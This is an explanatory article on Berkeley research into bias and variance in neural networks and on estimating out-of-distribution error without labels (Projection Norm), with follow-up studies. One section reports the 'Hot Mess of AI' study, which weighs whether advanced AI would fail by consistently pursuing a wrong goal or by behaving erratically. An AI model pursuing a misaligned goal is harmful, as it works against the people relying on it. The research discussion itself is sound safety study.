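# Jacob Steinhardt's group on predicting out-of-distribution error and on bias and variance in neural networks

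## The two questions and the terms needed to follow them

Between 2020 and 2022, Jacob Steinhardt, Yi Ma and their students at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how well neural networks predict on data they were not trained on. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set from examples during training. The group wanted to know why larger networks often make fewer errors than classical statistics predicts. They also looked for a way to estimate a network's error on data that differ from its training data and come without correct answers.

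Both questions grew out of practical difficulties. The usual way to judge a model is to keep some labelled examples out of training and count its mistakes on them. This works as long as new inputs come from the same source as the old ones. A network that reads road signs may pass such a test on clear photographs and then have to read signs through fog, snow or a dirty lens. We can infer very little from its test score about how well it will do in those conditions. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) starts from this problem.

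Theory and practice disagreed about model size. Textbooks taught that a model with too many parameters learns chance details of its training examples along with the pattern, and so does badly on new ones. But practitioners kept getting better results by adding units to their networks, sometimes until they ran out of memory, as Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) observed in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*.

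Zitong Yang and Yaodong Yu were joint first authors of both papers and of a third published between them. For the 2020 paper, they worked with Chong You, Steinhardt and Ma, and found that one component of a network's error, the variance, rises to a single peak and then falls as the network grows. Edgar Dobriban, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, joined them for *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2021), which applies the same measurements to networks trained on deliberately perturbed inputs. Alexander Wei joined for the 2022 paper, which proposed Projection Norm, a score meant to track error without labels. Yang has since turned to the limits that human-made data and methods place on language models, in the Stanford dissertation *Continually self-improving AI* (2026). Yu's University of Maryland page still lists out-of-distribution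 generalization as an interest. Steinhardt now runs Transluce, a non-profit laboratory for understanding and debugging AI systems, according to LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt*. Wei has worked on general-purpose reasoning models at OpenAI, and a Scientific American interview covers that work.

### Bias, variance and risk

Supervised training starts from n pairs, each made of an input (say, a photograph) and a label (its correct class). In a task with k classes, the label is a list of k numbers, 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The network outputs k numbers that add up to 1 and serve as its probabilities for the classes. A loss function measures the gap between output and label, and training adjusts the network's parameters in many small steps until the average loss on the n pairs is low. The training error is the share of those pairs that the network classifies wrongly, and the test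 error is the same share measured on examples kept out of training.

For bias and variance the convenient loss is squared error: subtract the label from the output entry by entry, square the differences and add them up. Now suppose that someone collects a fresh training set of the same size from the same source, trains a new network on it, and does this many times over. Each run ends in a slightly different network, so for any test input x the predictions f(x) scatter around an average prediction, written f̄(x). Variance is the mean squared distance between the single predictions and that average. Squared bias is the squared distance between the average prediction and the label y, in other words the error that remains after averaging over all the runs. Risk is the expected squared error of one run. Averaged over test examples, the three quantities obey an exact identity:

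$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-f(x)\|^2}_{\text{risk}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-\bar f(x)\|^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-\bar f(x)\|^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

We can prove this by writing y − f as (y − f̄) + (f̄ − f) and squaring the sum. The cross term averages to zero because the deviations of f from its mean average to zero.

Conventions for measuring bias differ slightly. Yang and colleagues measure it against the label itself, so their bias includes the unavoidable error from ambiguous inputs. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat counted that error separately in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992).

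It is impossible to train on an unlimited number of fresh datasets, so Yang and colleagues mostly used two at a time. They split the training examples randomly into halves, trained one network on each half and compared the outputs on the same test inputs. For example, in a two-class problem where the true label is (1, 0), the first network might return (0.8, 0.2) and the second (0.6, 0.4).

The first network's squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, and the second's is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. Their mean, 0.20, estimates the risk. The average prediction is (0.7, 0.3), and each network's prediction differs from it by 0.1 in both entries, a squared distance of 0.02. The variance estimate is the sum of these squared distances divided by the number of networks minus one, which gives (0.02 + 0.02) / 1 = 0.04. The rest of the risk, 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16, is the estimate of squared bias.

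Computing the bias directly from the average prediction gives 0.18, the squared distance from (0.7, 0.3) to (1, 0), rather than 0.16. The extra 0.02 is the variance of the average itself, which is half the variance of a single run because the average is taken over two runs. The subtraction removes this excess. Statisticians call the variance estimate unbiased because, over many repetitions, it equals the true variance on average.

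These figures are unreliable for a single test input, but they stabilize when the experimenter averages them over a whole test set and repeats the procedure with new random splits. A drawback of the method is that each network learns from only half the examples. On CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, each network trains on 25,000 images instead of 50,000, so the measured bias and variance are those of networks trained on the smaller set.

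### The U-shaped curve and double descent

In the classical account of model size, a network with a single hidden unit (a unit between input and output) can represent few functions. It makes much the same errors whatever data it is trained on, so its bias is high and its variance low. A network with many hidden units can fit every training point, including accidental ones, which lowers the bias and raises the variance. On this account, adding the falling bias curve to the rising variance curve gives a U-shaped risk curve, and the modeller should choose the size at its lowest point.

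Geman and colleagues tested this on 1,200 handwritten digits from twelve people, which they made harder by flipping each pixel with probability 0.2. They trained networks on sets of 200 digits, usually fifty sets for each network size. As expected, bias fell and variance rose with the number of hidden units. They also noted a dip in variance among their largest networks, which they thought came from training that had not fully converged and perhaps from their choice to stop training early. Neal (2019) argued in a Montreal master's thesis, *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, that strong evidence for the trade-off in neural networks had never existed and that textbooks needed revising.

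Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) made it much clearer what happens beyond the U in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. They plotted test risk for models ranging from far too small to far larger than the data seemed to justify. The risk followed the familiar U up to a peak, then fell again, typically to below the bottom of the U. They named this shape double descent. The peak is at the interpolation threshold, where a model is just large enough to fit its training data perfectly.

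One of their experiments fitted a weighted sum of random features to 10,000 handwritten digits. The error peaked at exactly 10,000 features, where the model was useless as a classifier. With more features, the error dropped below the lowest that any small model had reached. For an ordinary network, the threshold is at about one parameter per training example per class. For 4,000 digits in ten classes, that is 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units in a single layer. By the same rule, the threshold for ImageNet, with about a million images in a thousand classes, is around a billion parameters. Many ImageNet networks at the time had fewer, so even a very large network could fall on the classical side of the threshold.

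The rule also suggests that the 1992 dip may have been real. For 200 digits in ten classes, the threshold is about 2,000 parameters, and the largest network in that experiment, with 24 hidden units, had about 6,400. The evidence for the dip is weak, though, because it comes from ten training runs that were all stopped early.

Belkin and colleagues explained the second descent by the number of ways a model can fit the training data. At the threshold, the model has barely enough freedom to fit every training point, and it usually needs large coefficients to do so, which make the fit jagged. A bigger model can fit the same points in many ways, and the common training methods seem to find smoother fits with small coefficients. The explanation is plausible, and their measurements of coefficient size support it for random features. Yang and colleagues saw two remaining puzzles. Double descent did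 not appear reliably in modern networks, and researchers sometimes had to add wrong labels to the training data on purpose to see the peak. A risk curve alone also does not show whether bias or variance produces the peak. Answering that requires measuring the two separately while changing the network's width, which is the number of units or filters in each layer.

### Data that differ from the training data

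Everything so far applies when test examples come from the same source as the training examples. A difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift, and the share of wrong answers on the new data is called the out-of-distribution (OOD) error.

The group's main example was CIFAR10-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It consists of CIFAR10 test images that a program has damaged. The standard set has fifteen kinds of damage in four families: noise, blur, weather such as snow and fog, and digital faults such as pixelation and heavy JPEG compression. Each kind comes at five severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supplied one extra kind per family, which is why the number varies between papers. The 2020 paper uses fifteen kinds and the 2022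 paper uses eighteen, which at five severities makes ninety shifted versions of one test set. Networks are supposed to train on clean images only.

Corrupting an image, for example by blurring it, doesn't change its correct label, so researchers can check any estimate of the error against the true figure. The shift is fairly mild, since the objects in the pictures and the frequency of each class stay the same. Even so, it is enough to show how little a clean test score can reveal about performance on corrupted images. On the ImageNet version of the benchmark, Hendrycks and Dietterich compared AlexNet, a network from 2012, with the later ResNets. Error on clean images fell from 43.5% for AlexNet to 23.9% for ResNet-50, but the extra error that corruption added hardly changed.

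### Estimating error without labels

Whoever wants to predict OOD error has three things in hand: the trained classifier C, its labelled training set, and m new inputs x̃₁, …, x̃ₘ. The labels ỹ₁, …, ỹₘ of the new inputs are missing. The unknown quantity is the share of them that the classifier gets wrong:

$$\text{TestError}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\{C(\tilde x_j)\neq \tilde y_j\}$$

The symbol **1**{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

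This problem has no solution without assumptions. Steinhardt and Liang (2016) explained why in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, written at Stanford some years before the Berkeley papers. Suppose a model learns to tell the digit 0 from the digit 1, and then the two labels are swapped. Every answer is now wrong, but the unlabelled images look the same as before, so they can't reveal the change. Any method therefore has to assume something about how labels relate to inputs, and the question is how much it has to assume.

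Steinhardt and Liang assumed that the input splits into three parts, or views, which are independent of one another once the true class is known, and that the loss is a sum of contributions from the three. Accuracy can then be calculated without labels from how often the views agree. In a simplified case, three classifiers answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent whatever the true answer. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability a² + (1 − a)². If they agree on 82% of inputs, a must be 0.9 or 0.1, and it must be 0.9 if they do better than chance. The full method handles many classes and views of unequal quality. It takes averages of the views' scores and of their products in pairs and triples, and solves for each view's average score for each class, given the true class. The risk can be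 calculated from those figures, but as with the choice between 0.9 and 0.1, some further assumption is needed to tell which class is which.

This gives a guarantee that holds however far the new data lie from the training data, but it relies on the views being independent within each class. Steinhardt and Liang noted that people write the digit 4 in more than one way, which makes the views dependent even within a class, and they extended the method to cover hidden subclasses of this kind. It is hard to see what three independent views would be for the pixels of an ordinary photograph. The 2022 paper assumes less structure and has a weaker goal, which is to find a score that rises and falls with the true error across many shifted test sets. Whether the score does so has to be tested by experiment.

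Two numbers summarise how well such a score predicts true error. R² measures how closely a plot of true error against the score follows a straight line. It is 1 if every point lies on the line and 0 if the line predicts no better than the average error would. Rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) compares only the order in which the score and the true error rank the points. It is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

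Suppose four shifted test sets have true errors of 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, and a method gives them scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The order is right, so ρ is 1. The best straight line predicts 3%, 26%, 49% and 72%, which gives an R² of 0.92 but still misses the hardest set by eight percentage points. If the method swaps the scores of the two hardest sets, ρ falls to 0.8 and R² to 0.39. Fitting the line requires the true errors of some shifted sets, so a user who wants a percentage rather than a ranking still needs some labels.

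## Experiments on bias and variance in trained networks

### Varying the width

Yang and colleagues varied only the width of a ResNet34, an image classifier with 34 layers, to find out whether bias or variance produces the peak in double descent. The network's layers apply filters, small pattern detectors that slide across the image. At width w, its four stages have w, 2w, 4w and 8w filters per layer. The usual width for CIFAR10 is 16, and the researchers tested widths from 2 to 64.

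For each width, the group trained three pairs of networks and used them to estimate variance and squared bias. For each pair, they randomly split the 50,000 training images into halves and trained one network on each half. They trained the networks to minimize squared error. Classifiers more often use cross-entropy, but the simple decomposition of risk into bias and variance holds only for squared error.

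Squared bias fell steadily as the networks got wider, while variance rose to a peak and then fell. Variance was also small, staying below 0.09 at every width, whereas the narrowest networks had a risk (squared bias plus variance) above 0.3. The risk therefore fell steadily too, with no sign of double descent. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that the peak in variance is already visible in plots by Neal and co-workers, who had reported that variance eventually falls in large networks but had not remarked on the shape of the curve or linked it to double descent.

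The sum of a falling squared-bias curve and a hump-shaped variance curve can take three different shapes, depending on the height of the hump. The invented numbers below are for five networks of increasing width, with squared bias of 0.20, 0.12, 0.09, 0.07 and 0.06. Only the scale of the variance changes from row to row.

| Variance | Risk | Shape of the risk curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.21, 0.14, 0.13, 0.09, 0.07 | falls steadily |
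| 0.03, 0.06, 0.12, 0.06, 0.03 | 0.23, 0.18, 0.21, 0.13, 0.09 | double descent |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.32, 0.49, 0.27, 0.16 | single hump |

This would explain why double descent appeared in some experiments and not in others. With correct labels, the hump in the variance is usually too low to show in the risk. To raise it, Yang and colleagues trained each network on 10,000 images and gave every label a 10% or 20% chance of being replaced by a random class. Variance grew, and the risk curve showed double descent. They considered why variance peaks to be the main remaining mystery, although they proved that the hump also occurs in a simple two-layer linear model.

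They repeated the measurement with other architectures (ResNext29 and VGG11), other image collections (CIFAR100 and the small greyscale sets MNIST and Fashion-MNIST), smaller training sets and weaker regularization. Bias fell and variance peaked every time. Most of these checks used a single random split of the data, usually into five parts, and variance can be estimated about as well from five networks as from three pairs. But without repeating the split, there is no way to see how far each curve would move with a new one.

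The group tested the consistency of its bias and variance estimates for a ResNet18 by dividing the data in two and estimating both quantities separately in each part. Averaged over widths, the estimates differed by 0.65% for bias and 3.15% for variance. In the main experiment the highest variance was about twice the lowest, so chance is a poor explanation for the rise and fall in variance as width increases.

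Small training sets are a bigger limitation. Peak variance was about 0.2 with 2,500 images per network, 0.12 with 10,000 and less than 0.09 with 25,000. Using the full 50,000 images would probably lower the peak further and move it to a larger width, since a network needs more parameters to fit more examples. The experiments are therefore good evidence for the shape of the curve, but they don't show at what width the variance of a full-size model will peak. The images were also all tiny, and the group did not try ImageNet.

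### Cross-entropy

Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. For this loss, Yang and colleagues used a decomposition that replaces squared distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another: D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q). It also needs a different average prediction. Instead of averaging the probabilities, we average their logarithms, take exponentials and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

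$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,H(y,f)}_{\text{risk}}=\underbrace{D(y\,\|\,\bar f)}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,D(\bar f\,\|\,f)}_{\text{variance}},\qquad \bar f_l=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\big(\mathbb{E}\log f_l\big)$$

Here Z is the sum of the exponentials before rescaling, and the variance works out to −log Z.

Suppose two networks again return (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4) when the first class is correct. The geometric means are 0.693 and 0.283, which sum to Z = 0.976, so the average prediction is (0.710, 0.290). The bias is −log 0.710 = 0.342 and the variance is 0.025. Their sum, 0.367, equals the mean of the two networks' losses, 0.223 and 0.511.

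The variance estimate for squared error is unbiased, but the group did not find an unbiased one for cross-entropy. Log Z is a convex function of the averaged logarithms, so chance errors in them push log Z up on average. This makes the variance estimate too small and the bias estimate too large.

The experiment showed the same thing. As the group went from one random split to four, with five networks per split, the bias estimate fell and the variance estimate rose, but both curves kept their shape. Variance was now about as large as bias, and the risk rose and then fell as the network grew, producing the single hump in the table without any wrong labels.

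### Depth and corrupted images

Yang and colleagues then compared ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers, all made of the same kind of block. Deeper networks had lower bias and slightly higher variance, by around 0.01. Since bias was the larger component, risk usually fell with depth. At large widths, however, the 50-layer network had somewhat more bias than the shallower ones, which the group attributed to difficulties in training it. A second type of ResNet and the older VGG networks showed the same overall pattern. The group speculated that in very deep networks variance might eventually rise by more than bias falls, but none of the tested networks was deep enough to show this.

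The group also measured out-of-distribution error by testing the networks from the main experiment on the corrupted images in CIFAR10-C. Bias and variance both rose, but bias accounted for most of the added error. Judging by the plots, squared bias stayed above 0.3 and variance stayed below 0.2 at every width. On clean images, the widest networks had a squared bias of roughly 0.1.

Averaging the predictions of several networks would therefore not help much, because averaging removes only variance. Looking for disagreement between networks may also miss errors. If networks trained on different halves of the data tend to make the same mistakes on a foggy picture, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Greater depth did help, as the deeper ResNets had lower bias and fewer errors on the corrupted images too.

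### Adversarial training

A small, deliberately misleading change to an image's pixels can make an accurate network give a wrong answer. Adversarial training is meant to prevent this. At each step, an attack searches for the change that most increases the loss while shifting no pixel by more than a radius ε, and the network learns from the altered image. This makes networks more robust but less accurate on unaltered images, even when the networks fit their altered training images almost perfectly.

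The loss of accuracy had two obvious explanations. Adversarial training might restrain the network, which should raise bias and lower variance, or it might force the network to draw a more jagged boundary between classes, which should raise variance. In the 2021 paper, Yu and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network ten times the basic width, on halves of CIFAR10. They raised ε from 0 to 20/255 (20 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale) and measured bias and variance on clean test images.

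Bias rose steadily with ε and made up most of the risk, while variance rose and then fell, so neither explanation was right. Variance peaked near the robust interpolation threshold, the point where the network can no longer fit its attacked training images. The group set this threshold at the smallest ε for which the error on those images, called the robust training error, exceeds 2%. The pattern also held on CIFAR100, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and when they stopped training early.

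Increasing ε looks like the width experiment in reverse, since a larger ε and a narrower network both make the training set harder to fit.

Yu and colleagues used the pattern to test simplified accounts of adversarial training. An account that predicts the loss of accuracy but gets the variance curve wrong is missing something. They tried the following cases:

- **Fixed Gaussian noise.** They added random noise to the training images once, before training began. Bias and variance both rose steadily, so this account failed. When they drew new noise for every batch of images, the variance peak returned. A plausible reason is that a network can memorize noise that never changes.
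- **Low-dimensional data.** Researchers often illustrate adversarial training with points in a plane, each surrounded by a small box that the class boundary must avoid. With two-dimensional data, the variance only rose. It peaked once the data had ten or more dimensions.
- **Logistic regression.** In a linear classifier with 100-dimensional synthetic data, variance peaked at the threshold. Bias dipped slightly before it rose. The hump therefore doesn't depend on the network being non-linear.

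The case against the two-dimensional picture is good but not conclusive, because the number of training points changed along with the number of dimensions. The group used ten training points per dimension, so the 20-dimensional test had 200 points and the two-dimensional test had only 20.

Most of the risk was bias, so a remedy had to lower bias to make much difference. At ε = 8/255, extra unlabelled images lowered both components, while adversarial pretraining on other data lowered mainly bias. Combining the two worked better than either alone. Early stopping reduced variance but slightly increased bias.

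Beyond a certain width, widening the network further did little to reduce bias. Variance rose up to the threshold, at a width factor of 4, and then stayed roughly level up to a factor of 20. This is a partial exception to the 2020 paper's finding that variance rises and then falls, since variance did not clearly fall here.

On CIFAR10-C, small perturbations during training lowered both bias and variance compared with ordinary training, but larger ones eventually raised the bias. With AugMix, which trains on blends of randomly altered images, both fell as the group made the alterations stronger. Changing the training data can therefore remove some of the bias, which makes up most of the extra error on corrupted images.

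### Bias and variance image by image

The 2020 curves average bias and variance over a whole test set. Chong You, a co-author of the 2020 paper, later moved to Google Research and helped study them on individual images there. In *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023), Chen, Lukasik and colleagues trained 20 copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, each from a different random start and on a different resample of the training images. For some CIFAR experiments they trained 100 copies. They calculated squared bias and variance separately for each test image.

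On images that the networks classified correctly, squared bias and variance were nearly proportional. A straight-line fit between their logarithms had an R² between 0.977 and 0.996 and a slope between 0.88 and 0.96 in four combinations of network and dataset. On misclassified images, squared bias was larger than variance.

Chen and colleagues also reran the size experiment on CIFAR10, with 50 networks at each of eight sizes. As the networks grew, average bias fell, while average variance rose and then fell, as in the 2020 experiment. The replication is useful because it used many more networks per size, although it changed depth as well as width. The close link between bias and variance was missing in the smallest networks and became clearer in larger ones.

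Their title slightly overstates the contrast between the trade-off and the alignment. The classical trade-off describes how bias and variance change with model size, and the alignment describes how they differ from image to image for one kind of model, so both can hold. Their curves still show the trade-off among small networks.

One of their explanations relies on calibration, meaning that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose that 80% of the networks call an image a cat with complete certainty, the rest call it a dog, and 80% of the images that split the networks this way really are cats. For the "cat" entry, the average prediction is 0.8 and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04 when the image shows a cat and 0.8² = 0.64 when it shows a dog, so its average is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, which equals the variance.

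If the single networks are less than certain, variance is lower than squared bias by an amount that depends on their uncertainty. This argument explains only why the two are equal on average, but the measurements show a close relation for individual images. It also assumes calibration, which can fail. Networks that are confidently wrong in the same way have high bias and low variance, and this may be part of what happens on CIFAR10-C.

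### The same decomposition in language models

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied the cross-entropy formula from the 2020 paper to a different source of randomness. They asked one fixed model the same question at least 30 times and measured how much its answers varied, without retraining any of the commercial models. For multiple-choice questions, they used ten random sets of worked examples in the prompt and collected three answers for each. Here, bias is a model's consistent error and variance is its inconsistency between attempts. They defined error-incoherence as variance divided by total error.

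Hägele and colleagues wanted to learn how advanced AI might fail. The errors of a system that consistently pursues the wrong goal would be mostly bias, while those of a system that behaves erratically would be mostly variance. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, which they consider their most robust finding.

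The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the trend on hard questions was noisy. Among other model families, Llama 3 did not follow this trend on the general-knowledge test. The group also trained small networks, from 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that minimizes a function step by step. Bias fell faster than variance as these networks grew. Averaging o4-mini's answers reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as expected from theory.

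Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the link between long reasoning and incoherence. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared short and long attempts at the same question, and found more incoherence in the long ones at similar accuracy. A LessWrong post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, suggests that a short argument may be able to justify fewer of the answer choices than a long one, whichever model is reasoning. The experiment does not rule this out, so the cause of the correlation remains unsettled.

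*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects to the ratio itself. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent, and a rock as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the "Hot Mess" paper, replied that such a model would put us in a much better position, and that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. The reply is fair for that example because the bias is tiny, but the ratio alone does not give the absolute size of the bias.

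The change in what counts as random also limits comparison with the 2020 results. Suppose one training run happens to produce a model that gives the same wrong answer every time. Yang and colleagues would count that error as variance, because another training run would probably not produce it, while Hägele and colleagues would count it as bias. The results of Hägele and colleagues therefore neither confirm nor contradict the hump in variance, and low variance across training runs would not mean that a language model answers consistently.

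## Experiments on estimating error without labels

In the 2022 paper, Yu and colleagues looked for signs of error in a network's parameters as well as its predictions. Their score, Projection Norm (ProjNorm), is based on what a fresh copy of the network learns from the new data.

### The ProjNorm algorithm

The method is for classifiers made by fine-tuning, which means taking a pretrained network and continuing its training on a new task. The group's image classifiers, for example, began as ImageNet networks and then learned CIFAR10 or CIFAR100. The algorithm needs the pretrained parameters θ₀, the finished classifier, its training data and m unlabelled test inputs. It has three steps:

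1. Run the classifier on the test inputs and record its answers. These are the pseudo-labels, and the next step treats them as correct even where they are wrong.
2. Go back to θ₀ and fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on the test inputs and their pseudo-labels for a fixed number of steps. Call the resulting parameters θ̃.
3. Fine-tune another copy from θ₀ in the same way, but on labelled training examples. This gives the reference parameters θ_ref. The score is the distance between the two sets of parameters:

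$$\text{ProjNorm}=\|\theta_{\text{ref}}-\tilde\theta\|_2$$

A larger distance should mean more error because both tend to arise when the test images differ from the training images. When the two sets have little in common, the pseudo-labels pass on only part of what the classifier learned, so the fresh copy ends up further from the reference than it would if the sets were similar. The classifier's training also prepared it least for such images, so it should make more errors on them. This is a heuristic, since data can be different without being harder, but the group also proved a version of it for linear models under certain assumptions.

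When the group replaced the pseudo-labels with the true labels in the second step, R² on CIFAR10 fell from 0.980 to 0.833 for a ResNet18, and by similar amounts for two other networks. Both versions used the same images, so the score must depend on the classifier's predictions as well as on how unusual the images are.

In the group's plots, the score ran from about 1.4 to 2.4 for a ResNet18 on CIFAR10 and from about 2.64 to 2.76 for BERT, a language network. Converting the score to an error rate again requires a line fitted to shifted test sets with known error. For example, if a score of 1.5 went with 10% error and a score of 2.3 with 70%, a new test set with a score of 1.9 would get an estimate of 40%. This assumes that the new shift follows the same line as the old ones, and the user has to fit a new line for each network.

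### Comparison with output-based methods

Most of the competing methods were output-based, meaning they used only the probabilities a classifier gives to the classes. The simplest is average confidence, which is the highest class probability for each input, averaged over all inputs. Entropy, −Σ p log p, uses all the class probabilities. It is zero when the classifier gives one class a probability of 1 and largest when it gives every class the same probability.

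Average thresholded confidence (ATC) gives an error rate directly. It sets a confidence threshold using labelled examples from the same source as the training data. If the classifier gets 6% of these examples wrong, ATC chooses the threshold so that 6% of them have confidence below it. If 25% of a set of foggy images fall below the same threshold, the estimated error is 25%. This works as long as confidence drops when errors increase, so it fails if the classifier is confidently wrong.

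The group also tested two methods that need extra training. One measures how often two separately trained classifiers disagree. The other trains a network to tell whether an image is upright or turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and uses its error on that task as the score.

For images, Yu and colleagues tested three networks on the ninety corrupted versions of each CIFAR test set. For text, they tested BERT and a related network, RoBERTa, on about a dozen datasets for language inference, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives R² averaged over networks.

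| Method | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | Language inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.904 | 0.916 | 0.505 |
| Entropy | 0.915 | 0.888 | 0.516 |
| ATC | 0.913 | 0.939 | 0.522 |
| Disagreement | 0.734 | 0.928 | 0.409 |
| Rotation | 0.816 | 0.866 | – |
| ProjNorm | 0.935 | 0.972 | 0.603 |

ProjNorm had the highest average in every column, mainly because it did better on the hardest test sets. All the methods did well when the true error was below 40%, but average confidence and ATC often underestimated the error when it was higher.

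On text, ProjNorm had a higher R² than entropy, but its average rank correlation was slightly lower, at 0.727 against 0.734. There were too few test sets for either difference to be strong evidence.

ProjNorm also did poorly in one of the image comparisons. For VGG11 on CIFAR10, its R² was 0.891, against 0.931 for ATC, and only the rotation method did worse. That result used the default of 1,000 fine-tuning steps. With 500 steps, as in the example command in Yu and colleagues' published code, ProjNorm's R² for the same network was 0.982. The weak result therefore seems to come from the number of steps, but a user without labels could not have known which number was better.

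ProjNorm makes different mistakes from the other methods. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR100, the group fitted a line to each method's scores and compared the residuals, the errors left over after the fit. The other methods' residuals had correlations of 0.65 to 0.98 with one another, but only −0.19 to 0.05 with ProjNorm's.

Combining methods with unrelated errors should improve predictions. Averaging ProjNorm with ATC raised R² from 0.978 to 0.982, and so explained about a fifth of the variation that ProjNorm alone left unexplained.

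### Sample size and known failures

ProjNorm needs many test inputs (10,000 by default) because it trains a network on them. With 1,000 inputs, R² was still 0.980 on CIFAR10 and 0.942 on CIFAR100, but with 100 it fell to 0.784 and 0.466. The group also reduced the number of fine-tuning steps in proportion, to only ten in the smallest test, so some of the drop may come from too little training rather than too little data.

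The choice of reference model matters less. On CIFAR10, using the finished classifier as the reference worked at least as well as training a new one (R² of 0.989 against 0.980 for ResNet18). Reusing the classifier also saves a round of training, and the user doesn't need the original training data to compute the score.

The group ran a harder test on adversarial examples, which are images altered to make the network fail. They attacked the whole CIFAR10 test set and used a line fitted to CIFAR10-C to convert each method's score into an error rate. Under the strongest attack, the network got every image wrong. ProjNorm's estimate was 28.1% error, while the estimates from average confidence, entropy and ATC were below zero because the network was very confident in its wrong answers.

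Only ProjNorm still detected a problem, but its estimate of 28% would badly mislead anyone who relied on it. It was also the least accurate method under the weakest attack, where the true error was 31.4%. ProjNorm estimated 7.2%, and average confidence estimated 19.3%.

ProjNorm usually overpredicted error in a test of label shift, a change in how often each class occurs. The group sorted the 100 classes of CIFAR100 by difficulty and split the test set into five subsets of twenty classes each. ProjNorm did worse than the other methods on these subsets. Its score grows with any difference between two datasets, even when the difference makes the task easier.

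### Results on natural shifts

Corruptions are convenient for research because a program can produce as many as needed. Natural shifts, such as from photographs to drawings, are harder to describe and may alter many things at once. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) tested ProjNorm on both kinds of shift in *MANO*. They were promoting a competing method, MaNo, so they had no particular reason to seek out the settings that best suited ProjNorm.

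MaNo is output-based and needs no training. It turns the network's raw outputs into probabilities, raises each probability to the fourth power, averages the results over all inputs and classes, and takes the fourth root. A higher score means greater confidence. With two classes, a prediction of (0.9, 0.1) gives 0.76 and (0.5, 0.5) gives 0.50. The usual conversion to probabilities uses an exponential, which can magnify errors in the raw outputs. When the network is unsure across the test set, MaNo replaces the exponential eᑫ with 1 + q + q²/2, which grows more slowly.

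The table shows R² averaged over three networks, recalculated from the results for each network because some of the printed averages are wrong. On Entity-13, for example, ProjNorm's three values are 0.952, 0.944 and 0.950, but its printed average is 0.839, which is the average for the method in the neighbouring column.

| Dataset | Kind of shift | Average confidence | ProjNorm | MaNo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
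| CIFAR10 | corruption | 0.916 | 0.947 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR100 | corruption | 0.935 | 0.986 | 0.996 |
| TinyImageNet | corruption | 0.699 | 0.971 | 0.980 |
| ImageNet | corruption | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| PACS | natural | 0.437 | 0.293 | 0.891 |
| Office-Home | natural | 0.768 | 0.135 | 0.855 |
| DomainNet | natural | 0.671 | 0.267 | 0.902 |
| RR1-WILDS | natural | 0.937 | 0.868 | 0.977 |

On corruptions, ProjNorm did about as well as in 2022. It also did well on four datasets with subpopulation shifts, where the mix of subtypes within each class changes, averaging 0.91 to 0.95. But it did very badly on PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, which contain pictures of the same kinds of objects in different styles. Plain average confidence did better on all three. The rotation method, one of the weaker ones on CIFAR10, reached 0.849 on PACS and 0.832 on Office-Home.

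A faulty implementation of ProjNorm is an unlikely explanation, because Xie and colleagues nearly matched the original results on corruptions. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR100, they got an R² of 0.979, compared with 0.978 in the 2022 paper. A shortage of images is also unlikely to explain the result on DomainNet, which has almost 590,000.

The cause may be the same as with label shift. A sketch differs from a photograph in many ways, and only some of them make the object harder to recognize. Nobody has directly shown that this is the cause. PACS and Office-Home also have only four styles each, so their R² values come from far fewer test sets than those for corruptions.

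### A cheaper score from gradients

ProjNorm is also slow, because each new dataset requires another round of fine-tuning. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, keep the pseudo-labels but avoid most of the training. They calculate the gradient of the trained classifier's loss on the pseudo-labelled data, which shows how training would change each parameter. They do this only for the last layer and use the gradient's size as the score, which they call GdScore.

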